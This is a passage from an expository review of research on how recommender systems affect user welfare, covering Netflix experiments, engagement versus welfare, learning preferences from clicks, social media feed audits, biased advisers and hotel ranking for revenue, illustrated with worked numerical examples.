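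The rest of the gain comes from matching titles to people. Zielnicki and colleagues compared users who were recommended a title with average users who were not. They attributed 51.3% of the difference in the chance of watching it to the first group's greater existing interest in the title, 41.9% to that group's stronger response to the recommendation, and only 6.8% to the effect that recommending the title would have on anyone. Targeting mattered most for moderately popular titles. Very popular titles appeal to most people anyway, and the least popular may be too niche to target well.

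The estimates assume that what the recommender shows is as good as random once the model accounts for the information the recommender uses. To check the model, the researchers ran a separate experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with their actual switching. But the model holds users' trust in the recommendations fixed, and people might stop following recommendations that became worse. The researchers therefore think the true losses would probably be larger. They decline to make precise claims about users' welfare.

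### The popularity default

A personalised recommender can still end up showing popular titles to people who would prefer something else. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, explain this with a recommender that gives each title the score

average appeal + w × estimated personal fit.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of data on the title. Suppose a hit has an average appeal of 6 and a less popular film has 5. The recommender estimates that a user likes the less popular film 3 points more than the average user does, and the hit about as much as the average user does. If w is 0.8 for the less popular film, its score is 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4, and it ranks above the hit. If w is only 0.2, its score is 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6, and the hit ranks higher.

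Less popular titles generate less data, so their fans are more likely to get this default. The recommender relies on what most people like because it has too little data about the individual. Like Haupt's recommender, it is not designed to favour anyone. The model predicts that better technology will shift a mature recommender mainly towards moderately popular titles, because fans of hits already get what they want and the most obscure titles still have too little data.

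Netflix tested this in an experiment with 8,559,252 subscribers from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement engineers made over 60 days. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix during the project, divided titles by number of plays into the top 5%, the bottom half and the rest.

The improvements moved recommendations and plays away from the top 5% of titles, mostly to those between the top 5% and the bottom half. The bottom half barely changed. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%. These changes are small, but they come from only two months of routine work on a recommender that Netflix had been developing for two decades. The results suggest that people with moderately unusual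 tastes gained the most from better measurement and that those with the rarest tastes gained little.

### Why more viewing does not prove a gain

Aridor and colleagues' model also shows why engagement is a poor measure of welfare. A recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal when the user chooses, but the bonus is not part of the title's true value. If the bonus is 2 points and watching nothing is worth 0, a user will watch a recommended title whose true value is −1, which raises engagement but leaves the user worse off.

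One user values a hit at 2 and a less popular film at 3. When Netflix recommends the hit, its appeal is 4 and the user watches it. If Netflix recommends the other film, the user watches that one and gets 1 more point of value. Engagement stays the same, because the user watches one title either way.

A second user values the hit at −4 and the less popular film at −1, so they would be better off doing something else than watching either. Recommending the hit has no effect, because it raises the hit's appeal only to −2. Recommending the other film raises its appeal to 1, so the user watches it, which increases engagement this time but leaves the user one point worse off.

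All the additional viewing in the model is of this second kind when measured by true value. The gains come only from people who switch to a better title, and engagement doesn't measure those switches. But if the bonus partly represents the effort that a recommendation saves, some of the additional viewing may be worthwhile.

In the experiment, users finished, or watched a good part of, 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. However, the share of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the improvements may have led users to try additional titles that appealed to them less. They tried to separate this effect from changes in the titles users would have watched anyway, but could not tell whether those titles had become better or worse. So users found more titles they liked, but they were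 not necessarily better off overall.

### Ratings when tastes differ

An experiment with average ratings measures welfare more directly, because the options paid out money. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) gave 2,279 online workers £2.50 each. Workers could pay £1.70 to take one of two quizzes about public figures and characters, earning £0.45 per correct answer, or keep the money and do a counting task.

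In some markets, one quiz was easier for everyone. In others, one quiz suited people over 50 and the other suited people under 30. Each market had equal numbers of both age groups. Participants arrived one at a time and saw the average rating that earlier participants had given each quiz.

Ratings worked well when one quiz was better for everyone. The last 15 of the 30 participants in each market earned 14% more than people who saw no ratings. Among those who took a quiz, the share who chose the better quiz rose from 32% to 73%.

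Where tastes differed, ratings had no detectable effect on average earnings. Bohren and colleagues' pretest shows why. Older people earned an average of £4.00 on their own generation's quiz and £2.38 on the other, while younger people earned £3.89 on theirs and £2.46 on the other. If a shared rating sends everyone to the same quiz, they average £3.14 or £3.23, depending on the quiz, which is close to the £3.18 they would average by choosing at random. A recommender can get close to the maximum of about £3.95 only by sending the two groups to different quizzes.

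The average did not change, but the two groups' earnings responded differently to the ratings. For each star by which ratings favoured the younger generation's quiz, younger participants earned £0.77 more. Older participants earned an estimated £0.19 less, but that figure is too imprecise to show a loss. The £0.96 difference between the groups' responses is statistically significant, although the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance.

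Early participants influenced which group benefited, because their ratings steered later participants. Bohren and colleagues tried hiding each quiz's ratings until it had five. This removed the influence of early participants' tastes but did not raise average earnings or make the markets' results more alike. Each market's results now depended on which quiz reached five ratings first.

Two other changes did raise earnings. One showed separate ratings from each age group, and the other replaced ratings with a personal recommendation based on how similar people had performed. Because age was the main predictor, everyone received a recommendation for their own generation's quiz. Average earnings were similar with both changes.

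These remedies worked because the researchers had built the quizzes around age, and about nine in ten people in the pretest did no worse on their own generation's quiz. A shop or streaming service first has to find out which characteristics divide its users. Participants also knew little about the quizzes beforehand, so ratings probably mattered more to them than they do to most shoppers.

### When options run out

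In the model by Besbes and colleagues, a public ranking by quality does not raise average welfare when only one person can have each item, as with holiday rentals. Suppose three people rent three homes whose quality is worth 9, 6 and 3 points. Every home is taken, so the average is 6 whoever gets which, and a more accurate ranking can only change who gets the best one. The rest of each person's welfare depends on how well the home suits them. A public ranking contains no information about that, so on average it does not improve the fit either.

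This argument holds only if every item is taken. With a fourth home worth 0 points, people who choose at random get an average quality of 4.5. If they follow an accurate ranking, that home stays empty and the average is 6.

A reliable ranking can also make all consumers worse off, as Laurent Bouton and Georg Kirchsteiger show in their 2015 paper *Good Rankings Are Bad*.

This can happen when places are rationed. Suppose 100 students choose between two degree programmes with 50 places each. Each programme suits a different half of the students, who would gain 2 extra points from attending it. One programme is also better taught, which is worth 3 points to anyone, but nobody knows which one. Each student therefore picks the programme that suits them and expects 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 points.

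Now suppose someone publishes a reliable ranking, and it shows that the first programme is better. Students had been choosing by fit, but now they all apply to the first programme, because 3 points for teaching outweigh 2 for fit, and a lottery decides who gets in. Students whom the first programme suits get 5 points if they win and 0 if they lose. The others get 3 if they win and 2 if they lose. Both groups average 2.5 points. Before the ranking came out, it was equally likely to favour either programme, so every student could expect its publication to leave them a point worse off.

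Prices can have the same effect. Suppose two hotels have no costs and plenty of rooms, and a stay is worth 10 points at one and 6 at the other. If guests cannot tell which is which, they expect 8 points from either and choose the cheaper one. Competition pushes both prices to zero, and guests keep all 8 points. With a reliable ranking, the better hotel can charge 4 points more than its rival and still attract everyone. Guests now stay at the better hotel but keep only 6 points, because the ranking raises the average value of a stay by 2 points and the price by 4.

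Crowding also causes losses, even if the recommender predicts each person's tastes perfectly. Suppose 100 people divide evenly between two beaches. The first is worth 10 points when empty and the second 9, and each visitor lowers the value of their beach by 0.08 points for everyone there. People get 6 points at the first beach and 5 at the second. If the recommender sends everyone to the first beach because they all like it better, each person gets only 2.

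In a 2026 simulation of travel recommendations, 27.8% of users were worse off even when the recommender had perfect information about their preferences. Crowding can cause this if the recommender evaluates each destination as though only one person were going.

The recommender maximises total welfare by sending 53 people to the first beach and 47 to the second. The 47 receive a recommendation that contradicts their own ordering of the two beaches, and they get about 5.2 points instead of 2.

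## What happens when the ranking is learned from clicks?

With enough data, a recommender can predict quite accurately what each person will click on. If people mostly click on what is good for them and sometimes slip, their clicks are a noisy measure of their true preference ordering. But if they regularly click on things that do them little good, the recommender learns the wrong ordering, and more data won't fix that. To tell these cases apart, we need to know which preferences count as the true ones.

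### Which preferences are the true ones?

Suppose someone opens a video app to watch a documentary but watches an hour of short clips instead. Their *choice* is the clips, but their *stated preference*, which is what they tell a survey, may be the documentary. Their *considered judgement*, which is what they would choose with the relevant facts and time to think, could be either one. They might regret the hour, or decide that after a hard day the clips were what they needed.

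Nobody can observe considered judgement directly, so researchers often use survey answers in its place. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* describes stated preferences as proxies for what users would choose after careful thought. Survey answers, like clicks, are only proxies, and they can have their own errors, for example when respondents want to seem serious.

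In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. The field needs one because it usually justifies recommenders by their effect on welfare, on the grounds that they estimate people's preferences and use them to find items that are good for those people. Khosrowi and Beck find only vague appeals to economic theories that decades of behavioural research have contradicted.

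Economists have not agreed on a replacement. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) compares several proposals for judging welfare when people choose inconsistently. Some assume that people have well-defined goals, which we can work out from their choices. Others assume that we can measure well-being directly. The paper finds serious conceptual difficulties in both approaches.

### Finding an order in inconsistent choices

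Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, offer a formal way to get from inconsistent choices to a preference order. Take any candidate order. For each choice a person made, count the options on the menu that the candidate ranks above the one they picked. The *swaps index* is the lowest average count that any order can achieve:

I = the minimum over all orders P of Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a),

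where f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the person faced menu A and picked a. The order that achieves the minimum is the *swaps preference*, the method's best guess at the true preference ordering.

Suppose a user made these 20 choices on a streaming service:

| Menu | Documentary | Comedy | Reality show |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Documentary and reality show | 4 | – | 1 |
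| Comedy and reality show | – | 4 | 1 |

No single order explains all the choices. Under the order documentary, comedy, reality show, the three comedy choices from the full menu count one swap each and the two reality show choices from it count two each. The two reality show choices from the shorter menus count one each. The total is 9 swaps, or 0.45 per choice. The order comedy, documentary, reality show gives 11 swaps and the other four orders give at least 13, so the method ranks documentaries as best for this user and reality shows as worst.

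A more cautious rule, proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. It doesn't rank any of these three shows above another, because the user has picked each of them at least once when the others were available.

The swaps index treats picking the worst of three options as a bigger mistake than picking the second-best. But it counts places in the order rather than measuring value, so it has the same limitation as counting inversions.

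Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps preference is the person's true preference if the person picks the better of any two options more often than the worse one across the menus that contain both. The Plackett-Luce user meets this condition. Such errors therefore do not seriously hinder learning from clicks, because they cancel out over many choices. Lu (2023) extends the result to ordinary consumer purchases and finds that the required condition holds for some models of imperfect choice but not others.

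The original condition can fail when people overlook options. Suppose a user prefers the documentary, but the recommender puts the reality show first, where the user always notices it, and the documentary fifth, where they notice it 30% of the time. They pick the reality show 70% of the time, so the index ranks it above the documentary. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest a modified index for such cases. The problem is hard for a recommender to avoid, because its own ranking affects what people notice.

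The condition also fails if a user is tempted by the worse option more often than by the better one. The swaps preference then ranks the worse option higher, and more choice data of the same kind will not correct this error.

### One user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user who is tempted in this way. It compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

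In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of one user, who is scrolling through posts or videos. Each item is worth v points on average to the reflective self until that self has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Each item takes time that the user could have spent on something worth W points. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p, an item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content.

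A session has two phases. During the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. The second phase starts when the reflective self has had enough and lasts for as long as the items keep appealing to the impulsive self. That takes p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives

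engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Moreishness therefore increases engagement but reduces welfare. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. It foresees what the impulsive self will do and stays away if the expected welfare is negative.

The table shows what happens to a user with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8 as the content becomes more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
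|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users better off. It cannot observe welfare, so it tries out changes and keeps those that lengthen sessions. This works for a user without an impulsive self. If p is zero and better content raises q from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions grow from 5 items to 10 and welfare grows from 5 points to 10. But a user with p = 0.83 and q = 0.8 also has sessions of 10 items and gets nothing from them, so the platform cannot tell these two users apart by session length alone.

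If the platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. Until the platform reaches that setting, each increase in moreishness raises engagement, so every test looks like a success. If the platform increases moreishness any further, the user abruptly quits, even though engagement was at its highest just before.

Making content less moreish does not always help, because the qualities that make people watch one more video can also make the videos better. Suppose each increase in p raises v by the same amount, so that v = 2 + p. As p increases, welfare now rises to a peak of 6.5 points when p is 0.55, with sessions of about 6 items. Engagement peaks at 14.5 items when p is 0.90, and welfare is zero again. Pursuing engagement helps this user up to a point, but the platform can't identify that point from session length.

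Engagement can be misleading even when users have no impulsive self, because it counts items but does not measure how good they are. When p is zero, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowering v from 2 to 1.2 doubles session length but reduces welfare from 5 points to 2.

In this model, a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something, whether 5 points or a tenth of a point. Return visits still seem more informative than session length, since the reflective self decides whether to come back, and some researchers use them to estimate what users value on reflection.

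The model assumes, without argument, that the reflective self's preferences are the true ones. But someone who disapproves of all light entertainment might be better off if their impulsive self won more often. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit. If they are too optimistic, they may keep coming back even though their visits make them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media appeared no less happy than before, and some appeared happier. We would expect this if they had been gaining almost nothing from it, but it does not show that an impulsive self was the cause.

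### Popular and niche content

A ranking learned from clicks can also fail people who never act on impulse. A click shows that an item was better than the alternatives at that moment, but not by how much.

Suppose 80% of a service's users get 4 points from a popular title and nothing from a niche one. The other 20% get 4 points from a popular title and 10 from a niche one. The service shows two titles per visit and doesn't know which group a user is in. A pair of popular titles is worth 4.5 points to any user, because users can pick the one they prefer. Users watch something if it is worth more to them than the best other thing they could do. On each visit, the value of that alternative is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5 points.

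| Menu | Majority who watch | Minority who watch | Engagement | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular titles | 90% | 90% | 90% | 4.5 |
| One popular, one niche | 80% | 100% | 84% | 5.3 |
| Each group's best menu | 90% | 100% | 92% | 5.6 |

A recommender that ranks by expected engagement on the current visit shows everyone two popular titles. Compared with giving each group its best menu, this lowers engagement by only 2 percentage points but welfare by about a fifth. Almost all minority users watch the popular titles, so engagement barely reflects how much better off they could be.

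The recommender also cannot find this out. Both groups respond to popular titles in exactly the same way, so it cannot identify the minority however many visits it records. This differs from Netflix's shortage of data on less popular titles, because here the menu itself prevents the recommender from learning.

A mixed menu recovers about 70% of the lost welfare on the first visit. Minority users get a title they value highly, while majority users lose only the small benefit of a second popular title. Minority users always choose the niche title and majority users never do, so the service can tell the groups apart and show each its best menu from the second visit on. Compared with showing everyone popular titles, engagement is 6 points lower on the first visit and 2 points higher on each later visit, so the service makes up the loss after three more visits. Over a long period, engagement and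 welfare both get close to their highest possible levels.

The mixed menu is less worthwhile for a service that optimises only for the next click. If the minority were 5% of users instead of 20%, it would take 18 more visits to make up the lost engagement. Real choices are also noisier than these, which would slow the learning. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) criticise recommender research for this short-sightedness, which they say significantly harms users in the long run.

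### An audit of Twitter's feed

We can find out whether people want what an engagement-based ranking shows them by asking them about each item. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 US users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed.

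Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions its author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the tweets chosen by the algorithm differed from the most recent ones.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
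|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards their author's political opponents (+0.24), whether or not the reader was on that side, and made readers feel worse about their own opponents (−0.17). They made readers slightly happier too (+0.12), so the algorithm seems to have favoured emotional tweets in general, and angry ones most.

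The figures on what people wanted to see come closest to measuring welfare. Over all tweets, participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the most recent tweets, which counts against the view that engagement-based ranking simply gives people what they don't want. For political tweets, they liked the algorithm's selection less than the most recent ones. Internal tests at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. The algorithm can therefore increase time spent on the site while selecting political tweets that users like less.

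These comparisons are with a chronological feed, which isn't based on users' preferences either, so a small advantage over it may leave most of the possible benefit unrealised. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Rating some twenty tweets in a row may have tired them, though the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets' content.

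### Feeds built from what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see more of. Compared with the algorithm's selection, this feed was less angry, less partisan and happier. (That people preferred it proves nothing, since the researchers used the same answers to build it.)

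One drawback was that the new feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without such hostility. The simulation may also have lacked civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed, because it had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected by Twitter's algorithm.

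In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, young adults built feeds that resembled the engagement feed less than random feeds did. Their feeds leaned left, in line with the group's own politics, but mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement feed did. They also tended to put more trustworthy sources near the top.

In that study, participants first spent a minute scrolling through eight posts as they normally would. They divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but had not engaged with them more than with low-quality ones. In interviews, they then built a news feed from 15 Facebook posts for one of three fictional people, such as a young conservative.

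The finding about random feeds is weaker evidence than it sounds. The study used data from 20people and excluded four others because their behaviour matched their stated preferences. The engagement feed ranked posts by total engagement on Facebook, so it wasn't personalised, as a real feed would be. It also leaned right politically, unlike the participants' feeds. Part of the distance may therefore reflect how these participants differ from Facebook's users in general, rather than a conflict between what the participants wanted and what they clicked on.

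The two studies also asked people different questions. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see more tweets like a particular one. The young adults decided which posts from a politically balanced set would be good for someone else. People may value hearing from the other side in principle and still reject most individual posts from it. If so, stated preferences, like choices, don't form a single ranking, because people's answers depend on how they are asked.

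*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users set how much they want to see of each of 19 basic human values, such as caring, achievement and novelty, instead of asking them about individual posts. The list of values comes from a psychological theory. A language model labels the values that each post expresses, and the system combines these labels with the user's weights to reorder their own feed on X.

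In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, the researchers tested whether people could tell which of two feeds had been reordered. Participants could, although it became harder as more values were adjusted at once. Across 188 reordered feeds, the average Kendall correlation with the engagement-based order was 0.06. In this version of the measure, 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones, so about 47% of pairs of items were in the opposite order, close to the 50% expected from random shuffling.

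This many inversions show that ranking by values and ranking by engagement are nearly unrelated, but they don't show which ranking is better for the user. Users can also recognise their values in a feed without benefiting from it, because a post can express caring and still be dull or false.

### Experiments on live feeds

Experiments that change people's feeds for days or months come closer to measuring effects on their lives, but most have focused on politics. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. People who saw more of these posts came to feel colder towards the other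 party.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension reordered the feeds, and some rankings also added posts. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. According to the organisers' article, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations and social trust rose slightly. Surveys shown within the feeds found no effects.

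The organisers acknowledge that the change in polarisation is small but consider it important, partly because it compares well with earlier experiments. A more relevant result for users' welfare is that the researchers could depart from the platforms' order without reducing engagement. A platform may therefore have some freedom to choose among orders that keep people equally engaged. The experiment gives little reason to think these particular orders made people's time online more worthwhile.

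Rankings can also change the preferences by which we would judge them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Someone whose views change this way may later say they want posts they would have rejected before. A survey would then show that the feed suits them, but not that it had served their original preferences.

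There is still little direct evidence on well-being. Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, registered a laboratory experiment on how social media content affects well-being and scheduled it to end in June 2026.

### Why recommenders still use clicks

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to learn from behaviour. As Schnabel and colleagues (2020) explain, a system can record clicks and scrolling without any effort from the user, while ratings and labels take work. A platform therefore has behavioural data on almost everyone, but survey answers from only a few people about a few items. Users also give up time to watch a video, whereas they give up nothing to tell a survey that they like documentaries. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns against naively reading behaviour as true preference but accepts that it can carry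 crucial information about what people value.

The shortage of survey data matters for welfare because it adds random error to the ranking. If a recommender estimates people's considered judgement from only three survey answers per person, it will often be wrong, especially for people with unusual tastes. They could be better off with a ranking based on thousands of clicks, even if clicks are a somewhat distorted guide to what they value.

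A recommender that learns from similar users' behaviour can miss differences in their preferences. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* points out that two people may go to the same places even though one hardly minds the journey and the other hates it. Recommending the same distant restaurant to both could help one and harm the other.

One solution is to use a few survey answers to interpret many clicks. Suppose 20% of people who see a sensational headline click on it, and a survey finds that 30% of those who clicked were glad they did. A second article gets clicks from 10% of people, and 80% of them were glad. Ranking by clicks puts the sensational article first, but ranking by the share of all viewers who click and are glad puts it second, because its share is 6% and the other article's is 8%. The platform only needs to survey enough readers to learn what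 kinds of articles people regret opening, and can then apply this to articles it hasn't asked about.

Milli has worked on a method of this type that uses passive engagement only as far as it predicts stated preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of additional data can help a platform learn how moreish its content is. The approach still depends on honest and reasonably thoughtful answers. It also assumes that the link between clicking on something and being glad to have seen it stays the same after the ranking changes. That may not hold, so the platform has to keep asking users.

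## What happens when the recommender has interests of its own?

A recommender that learns from clicks can estimate its users' preferences incorrectly even if the company that runs it only wants to serve them. Many companies also earn more from some options than from others, so they may gain by ranking those options above ones that users would prefer. How much this harms users depends partly on whether they know about it and can correct for it.

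### A bias the user can undo

Suppose a streaming service adds 5 points to the score of every film it produced. A user values films 1 to 4 at 10, 6, 5 and 0. The service produced film 2, so its score rises to 11 and it ranks above film 1. If the user knows about the bonus and can see who produced each film, they can subtract the 5 points and recover the right order. The only harm is then the effort of doing so. Even a fully reversed list does no harm to someone who knows it is reversed and can start at the bottom just as easily as at the top.

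Users who know about a bias still can't choose options that the ranking hides. If the service reverses the list and shows only the top two films, users can choose only between films 4 and 3, and the careful user gets 5 points instead of 10. Users also can't correct the order if they know that the service promotes some films but not which ones. When film 2 appears in first place, they can't tell whether its quality or the bonus put it there.

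### When a biased adviser is worth listening to

Advice is often just a yes or a no, which leaves out most of what the adviser knows. Calvert (1985) argues in *The value of biased information*, an article about political advice, that a biased adviser can then be more useful than a neutral one.

Suppose a user has a familiar option worth 8 points and hears of a new one, which is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. The new option is worth 5 on average, so without advice the user sticks with the familiar one. An adviser knows what the new option is worth but says only yes or no. If the adviser says yes to anything above 5, a yes raises the new option's expected value to 7.5, which is still below 8, so the user ignores the advice.

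Another adviser approves only of options worth more than 8. This adviser says yes a fifth of the time, and the new option is then worth 9 on average. The user follows the advice and expects

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.2 points.

For any threshold t between 6 and 10, the user expects 8 + (10 − t)(t − 6)/20 points. If t is below 6, a yes does not change the user's choice.

| Adviser approves above | How often they say yes | Average value after a yes | User's expected welfare |
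|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 7.5 | 8.00 |
| 7 | 30% | 8.5 | 8.15 |
| 8 | 20% | 9.0 | 8.20 |
| 9 | 10% | 9.5 | 8.15 |

The adviser with a threshold of 8 rejects the new option at most of its possible values, including many that are above average, and is biased against it in that sense. But the user would reject it at the same values, because the familiar option is worth 8. The adviser is therefore applying the user's own threshold, and no other advice could raise the user's welfare above 8.2. So this case shows that an adviser can be neutral between two options without being aligned with the person choosing, not that misaligned advice is better than aligned advice.

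The adviser with a threshold of 9 rejects new options worth 8.5 that the user would want, but the user still does better with this adviser than with the neutral one. Myers (1998) makes the general point in *When biased advice is a good thing* that a surprising recommendation, one that goes against an adviser's known leanings, is a warning that a neutral adviser cannot give. If the familiar option were worth only 2 points, the user would choose the new one by default, and the useful adviser would be an enthusiast who objects only when the new option is worth less than 2.

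Calvert concludes that a rational person may have good reason to consult sources that share their leanings. A shop's "recommended" badge raises the same issue. A customer who already has a good product in mind might be persuaded to switch by a badge that few products earn, but a badge that half the products have is useless to them.

### Advisers who respond to scepticism

So far, the adviser has followed a fixed rule. The economist Rasmusen describes a sender who knows a number x and wants a receiver to believe it is x + k. The receiver knows this. If the sender always adds k, the receiver can subtract it. But if the sender expects that, he will add 2k, and if the receiver expects that in turn, she will subtract 2k. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, so the receiver can't believe any exact report.

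In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what a recommender with interests of its own can still communicate. Suppose a travel site knows how much a user should spend on a hotel, on a scale from 0 to 10, with all amounts equally likely. The user wants to spend the right amount, and the site wants them to spend 1 point more than that. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between what the user spends and what that party wants the user to spend.

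The site can then credibly send only two messages, "below 3" and "above 3". The user responds by spending the average of the range indicated, which is 1.5 or 6.5. When the right amount is exactly 3, the site would like the user to spend 4. Both responses are 2.5 away from 4, so the site is indifferent between the two messages. It prefers to send "below 3" when the right amount is lower than 3 and "above 3" when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

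The next table shows the most detailed advice that remains credible as the site's interests move away from the user's. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Site's bias (points) | Distinct messages | Boundaries | User's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | None needed | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 and 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 or more | 1 | None | 2.9 |

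At a bias of 2.5 points, the site knows the answer but can't tell the user anything useful. This also hurts the site, because the user's errors move their choices away from what the site wants. Both would do better if the site could commit to a known formula, even a biased one, since the user could then reverse the formula.

*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) extends this framework to a leader who has some information of her own and can consult one or both of two advisers. One shares most of her goals, while the other knows more but is more biased. Each reports either honestly or uninformatively, and consulting either has a cost.

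An adviser stays honest as long as a lie would move the leader's decision too far past the one the adviser wants. On the scale from 0 to 10, with the kind of information the model assumes, a false report from a well-informed adviser shifts her decision by 2.5 points if she consults nobody else, so the adviser stays honest if their bias is at most 1.25 points. If she also consults a second adviser who is nearly as accurate, each report shifts her decision by only about 2 points. A lie then overshoots less, so the adviser stays honest only if their bias is at most about 1 point.

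If consulting is easy enough, the leader should consult both advisers when the better-informed one has a small bias. If that bias is somewhat larger, she should drop the loyal adviser, because listening to both would make the better-informed one unreliable. If it is larger still, she should consult only the loyal adviser, who knows less.

These results apply to a ranking only to the extent that the recommender reacts to its users' scepticism. A shop that sorts products by one formula for millions of customers is closer to the sender who always adds k, while a chatbot that can adjust its arguments to each conversation is probably closer to the strategic adviser.

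### What ranking for revenue costs hotel guests

The Expedia data that economists used to put a monetary value on position effects also let them estimate how ranking for profit affects customers' welfare. In *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, Greminger (2021) simulates one ranking designed to increase the site's revenue and another designed to increase customers' welfare, and compares both with a random order. The figures here come from the March 2026 version of the paper, which has had several titles.

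| Change from a random order | Expedia's own ranking | Ranking for welfare | Ranking for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Number of bookings | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |
| Welfare per customer who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

Customers who book get about three quarters as much benefit from the revenue ranking as from the one that targets their welfare, because the site earns nothing if nobody books. Suppose that moving a $100 hotel to the top brings 3 extra bookings per thousand customers, while moving a $200 hotel there brings 1. At a 10% commission, the cheaper hotel earns the site an extra $30 and the more expensive one an extra $20. In the Expedia data, too, cheaper and more appealing hotels gain the most from a high position.

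The welfare ranking sorts hotels by both how good they are for customers and how likely customers are to click on them, because a pleasant hotel doesn't help customers if it looks too dull in the list to click on. Lower scrolling costs account for only 17 cents of the $12.20 gain, whereas savings on search made up at least 40% of the gain in Ursu's simulation.

Earlier studies of the same data found more conflict between the site and its customers than Greminger did. Ursu estimated that ranking hotels by their value to customers would reduce revenue in three of four destinations, compared with Expedia's own order. Another team found that ranking for revenue substantially reduced customers' welfare. Greminger traces the difference to how the models explain position effects. The earlier models assume that customers know roughly what every hotel on the list offers but need more effort to inspect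 the lower ones. Customers would then click on a low-ranked hotel only if it looked especially promising, so they would book it more often after clicking than they would a higher-ranked one. The shuffled lists show no such pattern. In Greminger's model, customers don't know what is further down until they scroll there, which better fits the fall in bookings down the list.

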